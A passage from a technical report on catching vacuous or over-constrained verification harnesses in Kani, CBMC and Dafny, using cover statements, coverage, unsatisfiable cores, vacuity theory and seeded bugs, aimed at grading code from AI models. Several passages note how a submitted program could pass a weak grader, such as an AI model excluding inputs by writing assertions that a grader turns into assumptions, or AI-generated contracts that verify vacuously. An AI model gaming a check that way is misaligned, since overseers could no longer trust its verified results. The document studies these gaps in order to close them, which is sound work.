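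Function contracts complicate the first position because Kani applies the precondition only at the call, as Delmas and colleagues explain. A cover on the line before the call can therefore succeed on inputs that the contract then excludes. Under the contract that limits `inc` to values below 100, a cover for x = 4,294,967,295 succeeds before the call, although Kani never runs `inc` on that value. The cover has to go inside the function, or after the call on a saved copy of x.

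The fourth position needs the most thought, and it is the only one of the four that can expose a harness which allows many executions but omits important ones. The boundary values should come from the task statement, because values derived from the harness will only confirm what it already allows. For `process_record`, the relevant value is a count of 10, which fills the buffer and triggers the memory error. If the stub assumes `ret < 10`, CBMC will report that a cover for `n == 10` after the stub returns is unsatisfiable, which shows that the harness excludes this value.

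Kani's blog post works through a longer case. A function generates an array of five numbers in which, for every slice (a run of neighbouring elements), the last element is at least the sum of the others in the slice. The harness picks an arbitrary slice with a helper that amounts to this:

```rust
fn any_slice(numbers: &[i32]) -> &[i32] {
    let (start, end): (usize, usize) = (kani::any(), kani::any());
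    kani::assume(start <= end && end < numbers.len());
    &numbers[start..end]
}
```

Verification succeeds. A cover for an empty slice is satisfied, but a cover for a slice as long as the whole array is not. Rust's `start..end` leaves out the element at `end`, and `end` is at most 4, so no slice contains the last element, which rules out 5 of the 15 non-empty slices. The array [5, 8, 20, 57, 70] breaks the rule, since 20 + 57 is more than 70, but it passes because every slice that breaks the rule includes the 70.

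Keeping `start..end` and relaxing the limit to `end <= numbers.len()` satisfies both covers, and the bad array then fails as it should. Including the element at `end` by writing `start..=end` is a more obvious repair, but it satisfies the full-length cover while making the empty slice impossible. Nobody would have noticed this if the author had deleted the first cover after it succeeded. Cover statements are worth keeping in the harness because a later edit can bring back a gap or open a new one.

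ZipCPU's *Quiz #22* (2022), written for hardware designers, calls a failed cover check one of the most challenging things to debug, because there is no trace to show how close any execution came. A workable way to locate contradictory assumptions is to put a bare cover after each assume statement. In the harness that assumes `a > 200` and then `a < 100`, the first cover is satisfied and the second is unreachable, so the second assumption completes the contradiction.

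### The four harnesses for `mean`

With cover statements, the harness for `mean` looks like this:

```rust
#[cfg(kani)]
#[kani::proof]
fn check_mean() {
    let a: u8 = kani::any();
    let b: u8 = kani::any();
    // any assume statements go here
    kani::cover!(true, "call reached");
    kani::cover!(a as u16 + b as u16 > 255, "sum exceeds 255");
    kani::cover!(a == 255 && b == 255, "both at maximum");
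    mean(a, b);
    kani::cover!(true, "call returned");
}
```

The second cover does its addition in 16 bits so that the harness itself doesn't overflow. The table shows the results of the first three covers for the assumptions the report has used so far.

| Assumption | Call reached | Sum exceeds 255 | Both at maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| `a <= 128 && b <= 128` | satisfied | satisfied | unsatisfiable |
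| `a < 128 && b < 128` | satisfied | unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable |
| `a > 200 && a < 100` | unreachable | unreachable | unreachable |

The bare reachability check catches only the harness with contradictory assumptions, while the cover check for a sum above 255 catches both harnesses that let the faulty `mean` pass.

That cover has to come before the call. The faulty `mean` panics on every pair whose sum exceeds 255, so no such execution gets past the call, and a cover placed there would be unsatisfiable even in the harness without assumptions. When the code passes, a second copy after the call is useful for checking that the function returned on at least one pair with a large sum. A function that exits the program whenever the sum is large satisfies the first copy but not the second.

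If the task limits both arguments to percentages, a cover for a sum above 255 should fail. If the cover is satisfied, the harness allows inputs that the task excludes. The right boundary condition in this case is `a == 100 && b == 100`.

### Covering every condition of an interface

TF-RMM is an open-source implementation of Arm's Realm Management Monitor, firmware that manages protected virtual machines. Its developers apply cover statements systematically, taking the conditions from a specification. Each command in the firmware's interface has a set of failure conditions. Slides by Vafeiadi Bila (2024) describe each condition as a precondition that triggers the failure and a postcondition that constrains the state afterwards. According to the project's documentation page *CBMC*, a script generates a harness for each command from a machine-readable version of the specification. So far the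 script covers only some of the commands, and CBMC still reports errors for some of the harnesses.

The code that Xiong and Toth-Pal contributed in *feat(cbmc): add initial support for CBMC* follows one pattern throughout. Here it is in tidied form for an address that lies outside the permitted memory:

```c
bool trigger = aligned && !in_bounds;
__CPROVER_cover(trigger);
if (trigger) {
    bool expected = (result == RMI_ERROR_INPUT);
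    __CPROVER_cover(expected);
    __CPROVER_assert(expected, "out of bounds");
}
```

The first cover checks whether the harness can produce the situation, and the second checks whether the command ever responds as the specification requires. The assertion then checks that it always does. The harness for the command that hands a block of memory to the protected side has seven such groups, four for failures and three for success, and therefore fourteen cover statements. It ends with a call to `__tb_expect_fail`, which is meant to hold a must-fail assertion but is still empty in this commit.

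One of those seven groups shows why the covers are there. The command must return an error if a block is marked as not yet handed over but its entry in the hardware's protection table is inconsistent with that. In the harness, a helper function derives this entry from the block's state, and for a block not yet handed over it always returns a consistent entry. The trigger can therefore never be true, and the assertion below it holds vacuously whatever the firmware does. An ordinary run doesn't reveal this, but a coverage run will report both covers in the group as unsatisfied.

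TF-RMM's developers run CBMC in three modes: one for the assertions from the specification, one for built-in checks for errors such as buffer overflows, and one for coverage with all assertions disabled. They commit a summary of each mode's results as a baseline, so reviewers can see when a change to the harness or the firmware loses a cover that used to succeed. Islet's *Verification* page describes a Rust implementation that reuses TF-RMM's input and output conditions with Kani, so the conditions aren't tied to one tool or language.

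Some other verifiers generate these checks automatically. Cadence describes a hardware verification tool that derives two covers from every assertion, one for its trigger and one for a complete example of the required behaviour, which is much the same pair as in TF-RMM. Certora's *Prover Release Notes* (2025) report that an optional check for trivially true rules now also works on programs for the Solana blockchain. These automatic checks find assertions that nothing triggers, but they can't determine which input values a task allows.

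### What a satisfied cover leaves open

A satisfied cover proves that one execution exists. With both arguments capped at 128, the cover for a sum above 255 succeeds because of a single pair, 128 and 128, while the harness omits the other 32,639 pairs that meet the condition. One pair is enough to expose the original fault. But suppose the AI model under test looks up the answer in a table:

```rust
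fn mean(a: u8, b: u8) -> u8 {
    HALF[a as usize + b as usize]
}
```

If `HALF` has 300 entries, the function panics on every sum from 300 upwards, which is 22,366 argument pairs. The capped harness produces sums only up to 256, so the function passes, and the covers for reaching the call and for a sum above 255 are both satisfied. The cover for both arguments at maximum reveals that the harness leaves out inputs, and writing it requires knowing only the range of the type.

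Boundary covers can miss inputs that an assumption excludes. The FreeRTOS harness for creating queues assumes that either the queue length or the item size equals a preset constant. Separate covers for a large length and a large item size would both succeed, because different executions can satisfy them. Only a cover that requires both at once would fail. In the function that panics on the single input 1023, an assumption that excludes 1023 still allows the smallest and largest values, so boundary covers succeed. Only the cover `x == 1023` would detect the exclusion, and nobody would write it without already suspecting the fault.

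The execution that satisfies a cover may also be impossible in the real program, since a stub can return values that the real function never produces. An unsatisfied cover isn't always the harness's fault, because the cover condition itself may be impossible. One example in Kani's documentation checks whether five arbitrary bytes can form valid UTF-8 text of at most one character. The harness excludes nothing, but the cover is unsatisfied because a UTF-8 character has at most four bytes.

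## Measuring what a proof exercised and what it relied on

A cover statement helps only if someone chooses the right condition to check. Two automatic measurements don't depend on that choice. Verification coverage is the share of the code under test that runs in at least one execution the harness allows. A dependency analysis lists the assumptions and statements that the proof used. Coverage is easier to get from Kani and CBMC, but it can reach 100% even when the harness keeps the checker from finding any failure.

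### How Kani and CBMC compute coverage

Ordinary test coverage relies on compiler-inserted counters that increase as the tests run. A model checker doesn't run the program, so it has to check, for each point in the code, whether any execution could reach it.

Kani measures which code a proof exercised with an unstable option, `cargo kani --coverage -Zsource-coverage`. According to Kani's design document for the feature, the Rust compiler first divides the source into regions, such as the condition of an `if` or one of its branches. Kani then puts a hidden `assert(false)` into each region, which works like the must-fail assertion at the end of a harness. Kani marks the region COVERED if the assertion fails, because some execution reached it, and UNCOVERED otherwise.

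A region can be smaller than a line. In the design document's example, the first part of line 6 is covered and the rest isn't. Kani's *Line coverage*, an earlier design that the developers cancelled, could only have labelled such a line PARTIAL.

The Rust compiler saves work by calculating some coverage counters from others. For example, the code after an `if` runs as often as its two branches together, so it needs no counter of its own. Kani can't use this shortcut because a nondeterministic input can lead to both branches, which would give the code after them a count of 2 even though the program runs only once. Kani therefore checks every region separately. In preliminary benchmarks, extending these checks to a project's dependencies at least doubled the running time.

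In CBMC, `--cover location` checks whether each basic block can be reached. A companion program, cbmc-viewer, shows the source code in a browser, with reached lines in green and missed lines in red. Because coverage mode excludes unwinding assertions, lines after a loop may be red only because the unwinding bound was too low.

ESBMC's *Coverage Analysis* describes a similar feature in another bounded model checker, the `--assertion-coverage` option, which counts the assertions that at least one execution reaches. This number is more useful to a grader than line coverage because anything below 100% means at least one assertion passed without being checked.

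### What the percentage leaves out

A coverage percentage depends heavily on which lines the tool counts. According to CBMC's documentation for cbmc-viewer, the viewer's reports list only statically reachable code. A function is statically reachable if a chain of calls leads to it from the harness, whether or not any execution follows that chain. Kani also discards functions it can't trace from the harness, and the draft of its reporting tool received no information about them. The full design adds a file that maps the whole project, so reports can include the discarded code.

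Suppose an AI model under test submits 100 lines of code: a 30-line parser, a 20-line checksum function that the parser calls, and a 50-line encoder. The harness calls only the parser and replaces the checksum function with a five-line stub. Executions reach 27 lines of the parser and all five lines of the stub.

| Lines counted | Reached | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 27 | 30 | 90% |
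| Parser and stub | 32 | 35 | 91% |
| Whole submission | 27 | 100 | 27% |

The tool's total excludes the encoder, because the harness never calls it, and the checksum function, because the stub replaces it before the analysis begins. Delmas and colleagues explain that in Kani, when the compiler looks up the original function's body, it gets the stub's body instead. The stub's lines may then raise the percentage, although the AI model under test didn't write them.

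Static reachability can also make the figure too low. If the parser calls a 200-line logging module only when a debug setting is on, all 200 lines still count as reachable. A harness that leaves the setting off, perhaps for good reason, would then score below 15%.

TF-RMM's documentation warns that if a missing include leaves a function undeclared, CBMC seems to silently ignore the function's body. The project can also build its harnesses with GCC, which may flag the mistake.

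A grader can avoid most of these distortions by setting the total number of lines itself. Before running the model checker, it counts the lines in the submission, excluding the harness, stubs and libraries. It then treats any function missing from the coverage report as uncovered.

### Full coverage with every failure hidden

The body of `mean` is the single expression `(a + b) / 2`, so one pair of inputs is enough to cover it. The harness that limits both arguments to values below 128 excludes all 32,640 failing pairs but still gets 100% coverage, the same as the harness without assumptions. Only the harness with contradictory assumptions gets a different result, 0%.

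The same happens with `process_record`, the loop that writes one element too many. If the stub returns counts up to 9, every line of the loop still runs. The write past the end of the buffer would happen on a line already marked as covered.

Coverage does reveal excluded inputs if the code has a separate branch for them. Here is another correct version of `mean`:

```rust
fn mean(a: u8, b: u8) -> u8 {
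    if a > 255 - b {
        ((a as u16 + b as u16) / 2) as u8
    } else {
        (a + b) / 2
    }
}
```

The first branch handles argument pairs whose sum doesn't fit in 8 bits. With both arguments below 128, no execution enters it, so Kani reports it as UNCOVERED. A reader who sees this will probably find the over-constrained assumption quickly.

However, a grader that required full coverage would reject the correct function, which handles large sums but gets incomplete coverage, and accept the faulty one, which doesn't handle them but gets 100%. A gap in coverage is a reason to inspect the harness, but it shouldn't lower the submission's score by itself.

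Coverage also doesn't measure what the harness checks. A line counts as covered if an execution passes through it, even if no assertion depends on the result. When CBMC runs with no checks enabled, as in the absolute-value example, the code can be fully covered even though CBMC has verified nothing.

### Unsatisfiable cores

A successful verdict means the solver found E ∧ A ∧ ¬P unsatisfiable. Many solvers can also return an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the formula's parts that is unsatisfiable on its own. For example, given the conditions x > 200, x < 100 and y = 3, the two conditions on x form a core, and y = 3 is not needed for the contradiction.

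For a proof, the parts missing from the core are the interesting ones:

- If ¬P is missing, the code and the assumptions contradict each other without it. The pass is vacuous.
- If an assumption is missing, the proof works without that assumption.
- If a statement of the code is missing, the property doesn't depend on what the statement does, or no execution reaches it.

*Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) uses cores to produce warnings in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny verifies each method against its contract and handles loops with invariants (conditions that hold on every iteration) instead of unrolling them. It passes the resulting formulas to an SMT solver, which is like a SAT solver but can also reason directly about things like integers and arrays.

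To find out which assumptions the solver used, Tomb and Joshi give each one a switch. An assumption P with switch v enters the formula as

v ⟹ P

so P has an effect only if v is true. The query then sets every switch to true, as a separate named fact. If the name of a switch appears in the core, the solver used the assumption behind it. Assertions and assignments get switches in much the same way.

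### Dafny's warnings

One of Tomb and Joshi's examples is a function `Find` that has a contract but no body yet. The contract guarantees an index strictly between two given indices, and a caller passes 0 and 1. No whole number lies between them, so after the call Dafny can prove anything, and it proves that an element of the sequence [42, 43] equals 45. With the analysis switched on, Dafny warns that it proved the assertion "using contradictory assumptions". A CBMC harness would have the same problem if no return value could satisfy a stub's assume statement.

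In another example, a binary search requires a sorted array, but Dafny only has to prove that the search never reads outside the array. That holds for unsorted arrays too, so Dafny reports the `requires` clause as unnecessary. The proof doesn't depend on the return statements either, and the log in Dafny's explanation of the feature lists them under "Unused by proof". The search could return any number and still pass. Execution coverage does not reveal this, because executions do reach the return statements.

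Tomb and Joshi ran the analysis on three codebases from Amazon's public repositories and Dafny's own, and on one non-public project. It produced 707 warnings for about 22,800 proof goals. Roughly three quarters concerned assumptions or intermediate assertions that the proofs didn't need. Among the rest were:

- 69 warnings from an inconsistency in the background axioms that Dafny itself adds to programs, which its developers have since fixed
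- 31 deliberate proofs by contradiction
- 17 places where a developer had written `assume false` to avoid a difficult proof

None of their categories is an accidental contradiction between two contracts, like the one in `Find`, perhaps because these were mature projects whose developers had already had time to find such mistakes. The 69 warnings are still a good argument for the method, since few contract reviewers would think to check the verifier's own axioms.

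The analysis added between 20% and 73% to total verification time, mostly because of a few very hard proofs. The median change was between −4% and 6%. The analysis also made proofs less stable. When Tomb and Joshi repeated verification five times with random variations, failures rose from 18 to 85 on one codebase and from 13 to 42 on another.

Tomb and Joshi compared the new analysis with smoke testing, an older technique that inserts `assert false` at many points and reports each one that the verifier can prove. On the non-public project, smoke testing took about 30% longer and gave 2,897 warnings, compared with 78 from the new analysis. The smoke-test warnings referred to Boogie, the intermediate language that Dafny translates programs into, and there were too many for them to classify.

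The absence of a warning is only weak evidence that a proof needed every assumption, because solvers don't guarantee minimal cores. A solver may include an unnecessary assumption in the core, and Dafny then doesn't warn about it. Tomb and Joshi say they haven't seen this cause trouble in practice, but they didn't measure how close the cores are to minimal.

A core can also omit an assumption that matters, because one formula can have several cores. Suppose the harness for the faulty `mean` assumes that both arguments are below 128 and that their sum, calculated in 16 bits, is at most 255. Either assumption alone is enough for the proof. A core that contains only one of them makes the other look unneeded, but deleting both makes the proof fail.

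### The limit below 128

When the harness assumes both arguments are below 128, the model checker passes both the faulty and the repaired `mean`, but only the proof of the faulty version needs that assumption.

The repaired function is safe on every pair of 8-bit numbers, so its proof doesn't need the limit, but the proof for the faulty function fails without it.

If the check fails without an assumption, that assumption is indispensable, and it excludes at least one execution that satisfies all the other assumptions but violates the property. An unneeded assumption can't have hidden a failure from this particular check, because the code also passes on the inputs it excludes. So the indispensable assumptions are the ones to review.

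An assumption that the proof needs isn't necessarily wrong, since it may be a legitimate precondition. The reviewer can check whether the task allows a concrete input, such as a = 200 and b = 100, which is much easier than judging whether the assumption looks reasonable.

A grader has to repeat the analysis for every submission that passes, because the same limit is necessary for one version of `mean` but not for the other.

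Neither Kani nor CBMC appears to offer such a report today. Delmas and colleagues' detailed account of Kani from October 2026 describes none, and leaves the assumptions to human review. There is no obvious obstacle in principle to adding one. Kani can use Z3, the same solver that supplies Dafny's cores, and Tomb and Joshi mention a research tool, VaqTree, that applied cores to bounded model checking in 2007. Most of the work would probably be tracking which part of the source each piece of the formula came from, as nearly all of the roughly 700 new lines of code in Boogie do. Certora's *Coverage Info* describes a comparable feature for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). The feature finds a minimal set of commands that the proof needs and can show whether every `require` statement in a rule is necessary.

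Users of Kani and CBMC can get most of the same information by deleting assumptions:

1. Start from a harness that passes, and remove one assume statement.
2. Run the model checker again. If the code still passes, leave the statement out. If it fails, save the counterexample and put the statement back.
3. Go on to the next assume statement until each has had its turn.

The pass depends on every assume statement that remains, and each comes with an input to compare with the task statement. If none remain, the pass doesn't depend on any assume statement. Removing each unneeded statement before testing the next also handles overlapping assumptions, because once the first of two is gone, the second becomes indispensable.

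For the harness that assumes `a > 200` and `a < 100`, the procedure removes both assumptions if the function is the repaired `mean`, and the vacuous pass becomes a real one. If the function is the faulty `mean`, the procedure can't remove either assumption. For example, removing `a > 200` allows the inputs 99 and 255, which cause an overflow.

Each assume statement requires one extra run, and some of those runs may be slow. Deleting an assumption that keeps the formula small, like the one in the FreeRTOS harness for creating queues, may cause a timeout, which leaves the question open. Removing an assumption that a pointer is valid usually produces an uninformative failure. The procedure also misses restrictions that aren't assume statements, such as the generator that returns `n % 128`. An unsatisfiable core could include that line, but it would appear among many ordinary statements that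 the proof also needs.

### The theory of vacuity

Researchers in hardware verification worked out the theory behind these checks. In *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) recount its history using the example of a rule that every request must be followed by an acknowledgment. A system that never produces a request satisfies this rule trivially. Beatty and Bryant called this "antecedent failure" in 1994 because the antecedent, the "if" part of the rule, is never true.

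Beer and colleagues at IBM then found that vacuous passes were common. Their figure of 20%, which Gurfinkel and Chechik quote from a 1997 paper, seems to summarize the team's experience rather than report a count from a controlled study. The team's claim that vacuous passes always point to a real problem also seems too strong. Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users regard some of these findings as meaningless, and the deliberate proofs by contradiction in Dafny code are a clear example of harmless vacuous passes.

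Beer and colleagues also generalised antecedent failure into a test for any part of a property. A property is vacuous in one of its parts if replacing that part with anything else leaves the verdict unchanged. In the example, the system without requests would also satisfy "every request must be followed by a fire alarm", so the acknowledgment is irrelevant. Kupferman and Vardi extended the test to more expressive property languages and examined the parts of a property in finer detail. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that could be made stronger without failing.

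Nobody has to try every possible replacement. If a part occurs only once, it is enough to try the one that makes the property hardest to satisfy, which is always either "true" or "false". A proof harness states that the property P holds on every execution that meets the assumptions:

(E ∧ A) ⟹ P

Replacing P or A in this statement gives checks that should look familiar.

| Replacement | Resulting claim | Meaning if the claim holds |
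|---|---|---|
| P becomes "false" | No execution satisfies the assumptions and reaches the check | The pass is vacuous |
| A becomes "true" | P holds on every execution, whatever the input | The assumptions are unneeded |

The must-fail assertion replaces P with "false", and deleting the assume statements is equivalent to replacing A with "true". Both checks are therefore cases of the same test.

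The shortcut can go wrong when the replaced part occurs several times in a property, and much of Gurfinkel and Chechik's paper develops a definition that handles this case. They also show that detecting vacuity is no harder than model checking for an important class of properties that must hold on all executions.

Vacuity detection keeps the code fixed and changes the property. Keeping the property fixed and changing the code gives a kind of coverage, which is why Kupferman, Li and Seshia, whose work from 2008 Tomb and Joshi build on, call the two notions dual. A statement is covered in this sense if some change to it would make verification fail. If a statement can change arbitrarily and the code still passes, either the property doesn't constrain that statement or the property is vacuous. (Changing the code on purpose is also the idea behind seeded bugs.)

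This standard is stricter than verification coverage. Changing a statement that no execution reaches can't affect the verdict, so every statement that meets the stricter standard also counts as executed. But a statement can be executed without meeting the stricter standard, as the return statements of the binary search show.

Even the stricter kind of coverage doesn't expose the harness's restriction to inputs below 128. Changing `a + b` to `a + b + 2` in the faulty `mean` makes the pair 127 and 127 overflow, and the harness reports a failure. The expression therefore counts as covered, although the harness excludes every input on which the original code fails.

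## Testing the harness with seeded bugs, valid inputs and real callers

A cover statement can show that a harness excludes the pair 200 and 100, and deleting assumptions can show that a pass depends on excluding it. To find out whether the exclusion matters, the grader has to compare the harness with something outside it, such as a fault the harness should expose, an input the task allows, or the code that calls the function.

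### Seeding bugs in a reference solution

A seeded bug is a fault deliberately added to correct code. If the harness passes the faulty version, it would also pass a submission with the same fault. Software testers use this method, called mutation testing, to evaluate test suites.

The reference solution for `mean` is the version that adds in 16 bits. The table shows four seeded bugs under the four harnesses from earlier sections.

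| Seeded bug | No assumption | Both at most 128 | Both below 128 | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add in 8 bits again | exposed | exposed | missed | missed |
| Look up the answer in a 300-entry table | exposed | missed | missed | missed |
| Subtract `b` instead of adding it | exposed | exposed | exposed | missed |
| Panic on every input | exposed | exposed | exposed | missed |
| Score | 4/4 | 3/4 | 2/4 | 0/4 |

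The score is the number of faults exposed divided by the number seeded. Restoring the 8-bit addition brings back the original overflow, which the harness limited to values below 128 fails to expose. The bug that panics on every input works like a must-fail assertion, since it goes undetected only if no execution reaches the function. The harness that scores 3/4 would still pass every submission with the short table, so the grader should require the harness to expose every fault.

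The procedure is:

1. Run the harness on the reference solution and check that it passes.
2. Put one fault into the reference solution, and find an input that the task allows and that crashes the faulty version in an ordinary run.
3. Run the harness on the faulty version with the same stubs, loop bounds and options as in grading.
4. Count the fault as exposed only if it triggers the check that it was meant to trigger.
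5. If the harness passes the faulty version, find what hid the fault, repair the harness and run all the faults again.

Step 4 matters because verification can fail for reasons unrelated to the seeded bug. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) examined an older score for Java specifications that counts every failed verification of a faulty version as a detection. The postcondition had rejected the fault in only 27% of those detections. Another 32% were timeouts, and the rest were other failures in the altered code.

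### Which faults to seed

For crash and memory properties, good bugs to seed include a loop that runs one step too far, a missing null check after an allocation, a buffer one byte too short, and arithmetic in too narrow a type. Bugs with rare triggers are more useful than bugs with common ones because they also reveal small exclusions in the harness. The checker misses a bug that crashes on half of all inputs only if the harness is very restrictive. A bug that crashes only when a buffer is exactly full can reveal a narrower gap, like the stub for `process_record` that never returns 10.

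Real defects also make good seeded bugs. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built formal specifications for 500 real software issues and required each specification to reject the code from before the fix. Amusuo and colleagues restored known vulnerabilities to test their harnesses. A new grading task usually has no such history, but earlier failed submissions to it can be used instead.

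cargo-mutants can also insert bugs into Rust code automatically. It reports the ones that no test catches, so a grader would have to run Kani in place of the tests. Many automatically inserted bugs only change a function's result, though. A harness that checks only for crashes should pass those, so they don't help in judging its assumptions.

It is better for someone other than the harness's author to choose the seeded bugs, because an author who forgot about full buffers when writing the harness will probably forget them again when choosing bugs. *SaltBench* (2026), a protocol for comparing ways of writing machine-checked software, calls a perfect score on mutants "a ceiling, not a strength", because the mutants "were authored beside the tests".

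### Changes that alter nothing

Some changes, such as writing `b + a` instead of `a + b` in `mean`, don't alter the program's behaviour. No harness can expose such a change, so counting it as a fault unfairly lowers the score.

Finding out why a change went undetected can take a lot of work. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) generated 118,458 altered versions of 794 Dafny programs, and the programs' contracts detected 82% of the changes on average. The team then inspected 284 undetected versions by hand, at about 1.7 minutes each. Of these, 157 behaved like the original, 77 revealed weak specifications, and 50 were inconclusive.

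Comparing the compiled programs automatically removes some harmless changes. Requiring a crashing input, as in step 2 of the procedure, excludes all of them, because a change that alters nothing has no such input. Ma and colleagues use a similar rule for two of their three verifiers, pairing each faulty implementation with a concrete input on which it breaks the specification. For an automatically generated fault, someone has to find that input, for example by fuzzing. If the search fails, the fault may be harmless or just very hard to trigger.

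### Seeded bugs in CBMC harnesses

In *How Verified is My Code?*, Groce, Ahmed and colleagues applied mutation testing to CBMC harnesses. One harness ran a quicksort function on every array up to a chosen length and checked that the result was in order. A tool generated 81 altered versions of the function, of which 75 compiled. With a maximum array length of 1, 71 of the 75 passed. Raising the maximum to 2 reduced that number to 26, and raising it to 3 reduced it to 8, so counting the versions that pass also helps in choosing an array length and a loop bound. There doesn't seem to be a comparable study of Kani harnesses.

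One of the last eight survivors overwrote an array element instead of swapping two elements. The harness didn't catch this because it checked the order of the output but not whether the output contained the same numbers as the input. After the team added that check, the harness caught the fault. A looser assumption wouldn't have helped, because the harness already allowed the inputs that triggered the fault.

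The team also introduced errors into the harnesses to see whether the seeded bugs would reveal them. When a changed assumption shortened the longest array by one, the quicksort harness detected 19 fewer faults. In a binary search harness, an off-by-one error in an assumption left element 0 out of a check, and only one fault went undetected as a result. This is a good reason to examine every undetected fault instead of setting a pass mark of 80% or 90%.

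Another of their cases is a substring search from Mozilla's JavaScript engine, which starts with an assertion that the pattern length is within limits. The team first turned this assertion into an assumption, a natural way to treat a precondition. The harness then missed faults in the condition, including some that made it discard too many valid inputs. They fixed this by having the function return a special value for invalid input and checking that it did so exactly when the input was invalid. Together with earlier repairs, this raised the score from 72.3% to 89.2%, and the six remaining survivors were harmless. If a grader turns assertions in submitted code into assumptions, the AI model under test can exclude any input from the check by writing an assertion that rules it out.

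Seeded bugs can also reveal a problem whose cause nobody knows yet. Groce and colleagues had two versions of a harness for part of the Linux kernel. The faster one caught the faults its author had inserted by hand but none of the automatically generated ones. The team suspected a flaw in the harness or a bug in CBMC, and had already found several CBMC bugs during the project. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) also describes seeding bugs in a cryptocurrency wallet, where the author made 32 faulty versions of the program to check both the specification and the prover.

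### Replaying inputs that the task allows

The grader can also look for over-constraint directly, by collecting inputs from the task statement or an existing test suite and checking that each one gets through. This takes almost no computing time if the assumptions are in an ordinary function:

```rust
fn harness_allows(a: u8, b: u8) -> bool {
    a < 128 && b < 128
}

#[test]
fn valid_inputs_get_through() {
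    for (a, b) in [(0, 0), (10, 20), (200, 100), (255, 255)] {
        assert!(harness_allows(a, b));
    }
}
```

The harness calls `kani::assume(harness_allows(a, b))`, so the test and the proof always use the same condition. Here the test fails on the inputs 200 and 100. It runs without a model checker, and nobody has to decide whether a surviving change is harmless.

The test checks only the conditions inside `harness_allows`, so it would miss the generator that returns `n % 128`. To cover generators too, the grader can put a cover statement such as `kani::cover!(a == 200 && b == 100)` after the call and run the harness on the reference solution. For a stub, the grader can replay return values of the real function, such as a count of 10 for `get_record_count`.

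Kani's *From Fuzzing to Proof* (2022) describes another option, the Rust library Bolero, which runs the same harness as both a fuzz test and a Kani proof. This should make it easier to run saved inputs through the harness, including its input-building code.

The result depends heavily on which inputs are on the list. The limit below 128 excludes about 75% of all pairs, so five random pairs would all satisfy it only about once in a thousand tries. But people rarely choose test inputs at random, and a suite that tries 2 and 4, then 10 and 20, stays under the limit. The list should therefore include the extremes that the task allows.

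### Judging generated specifications with Spec-Harness

Spec-Harness, a tool by Misu and colleagues, applies the same idea to Java contracts generated by AI models and older tools. The contracts are written in the Java Modeling Language, and the OpenJML verifier checks them. A contract can pass verification and still be nearly useless, for example because its precondition rules out most inputs or its postcondition allows any result.

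The tool needs pairs of an input i and the correct output o, which it gets by running a reference implementation. It removes the method's body, fixes the input and output to these values, and asks OpenJML whether the contract accepts the pair. With ψ for the precondition and φ for the postcondition, the statement to prove is

ψ(i) ⟹ φ(i, o)

This is a guarded postcondition, meaning it restricts the output only when the precondition holds. Without the guard, a postcondition could lose points for inputs the contract doesn't cover.

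If OpenJML fails to prove the statement, the statement may be false, or the solver may have stopped without an answer. Spec-Harness therefore has OpenJML try to prove both the statement and its negation. The contract accepts the pair if the statement is proved and rejects it if the negation is proved. If neither proof succeeds within 300 seconds, the pair doesn't count.

The tool repeats this with altered outputs, such as the correct number plus or minus 1, which a good contract should reject. It also checks the precondition alone, on valid inputs and on inputs that make the method fail. These checks give four scores, which the last column shows for a contract for `mean` that requires both arguments to be below 128 and describes the result exactly. The test data are the inputs (10, 20) and (200, 100) with their correct outputs, plus five wrong outputs for each.

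| Score | What it measures | Contract for `mean` |
|---|---|---|
| Post-correctness | Share of correct outputs accepted | 2/2 |
| Post-completeness | Share of wrong outputs rejected | 5/10 |
| Pre-correctness | Share of valid inputs admitted | 1/2 |
| Pre-completeness | Share of failing inputs excluded | undefined, since no input makes a correct `mean` fail |

The precondition excludes (200, 100), so the guarded postcondition holds for that input whatever the output is. The contract therefore accepts all five wrong outputs, and the overly strong precondition lowers two scores.

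Misu and colleagues scored 14,934 contracts that OpenJML had verified. Only 35.6% reached 0.75 on both postcondition scores, and 25.7% got zero on every score because the contract had no postcondition or the AI model had changed the code. The six AI models tested included fairly old ones such as GPT-4o, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

Houdini, an older tool that uses no AI model, starts from a large set of template conditions and deletes those that the verifier refutes. It had the highest verification rate on both benchmarks, 94.2% and 66.9%. But a verifier never refutes a precondition, so Houdini kept contradictory ones. In 90.7% of its verified contracts with a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input, and the proof was vacuous.

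Coding agents can also use the scores as feedback. Misu and colleagues gave three agents access to Spec-Harness and tested the resulting contracts on separate data. They counted a contract as adequate if it scored at least 0.75 on both postcondition scores. The share of tasks with an adequate contract rose for all three agents. OpenAI's Codex improved most, from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on the other. Three of the six comparisons were statistically significant. With access, Anthropic's Claude Code produced fewer contracts that verified, because stronger postconditions are harder to prove.

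Two human raters agreed with the tool's overall judgment on 67 of 100 contracts. Most disagreements involved preconditions that reject valid inputs, because the overall judgment uses only the postcondition scores. The pre-correctness score matters more for a proof harness, and agreement with the raters on that score was fairly good (a kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### Checking assumptions where the function is called

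If a function belongs to a larger program, its harness may assume whatever the callers guarantee. Suppose `mean` adds in 8 bits, its harness limits both arguments to values below 128, and two functions call it:

```rust
fn average_volume(left: u8, right: u8) -> u8 {
    mean(left.min(100), right.min(100))
}

fn blend(pixel1: u8, pixel2: u8) -> u8 {
    mean(pixel1, pixel2)
}
```

To check the callers, the developer replaces `mean` with a stub that asserts what the harness assumed:

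```rust
fn mean_stub(a: u8, b: u8) -> u8 {
    assert!(a < 128 && b < 128);
    kani::any()
}
```

The proof of `average_volume` succeeds because the function caps both arguments at 100. The proof of `blend` fails because pixel values go up to 255, so somebody has to repair `mean` or change `blend`.

This is called assume-guarantee reasoning. The proof of `mean` shows that it is safe if the assumptions A hold. The proofs of the callers show that every input they pass satisfies A. Together they show that `mean` is safe wherever the program calls it.

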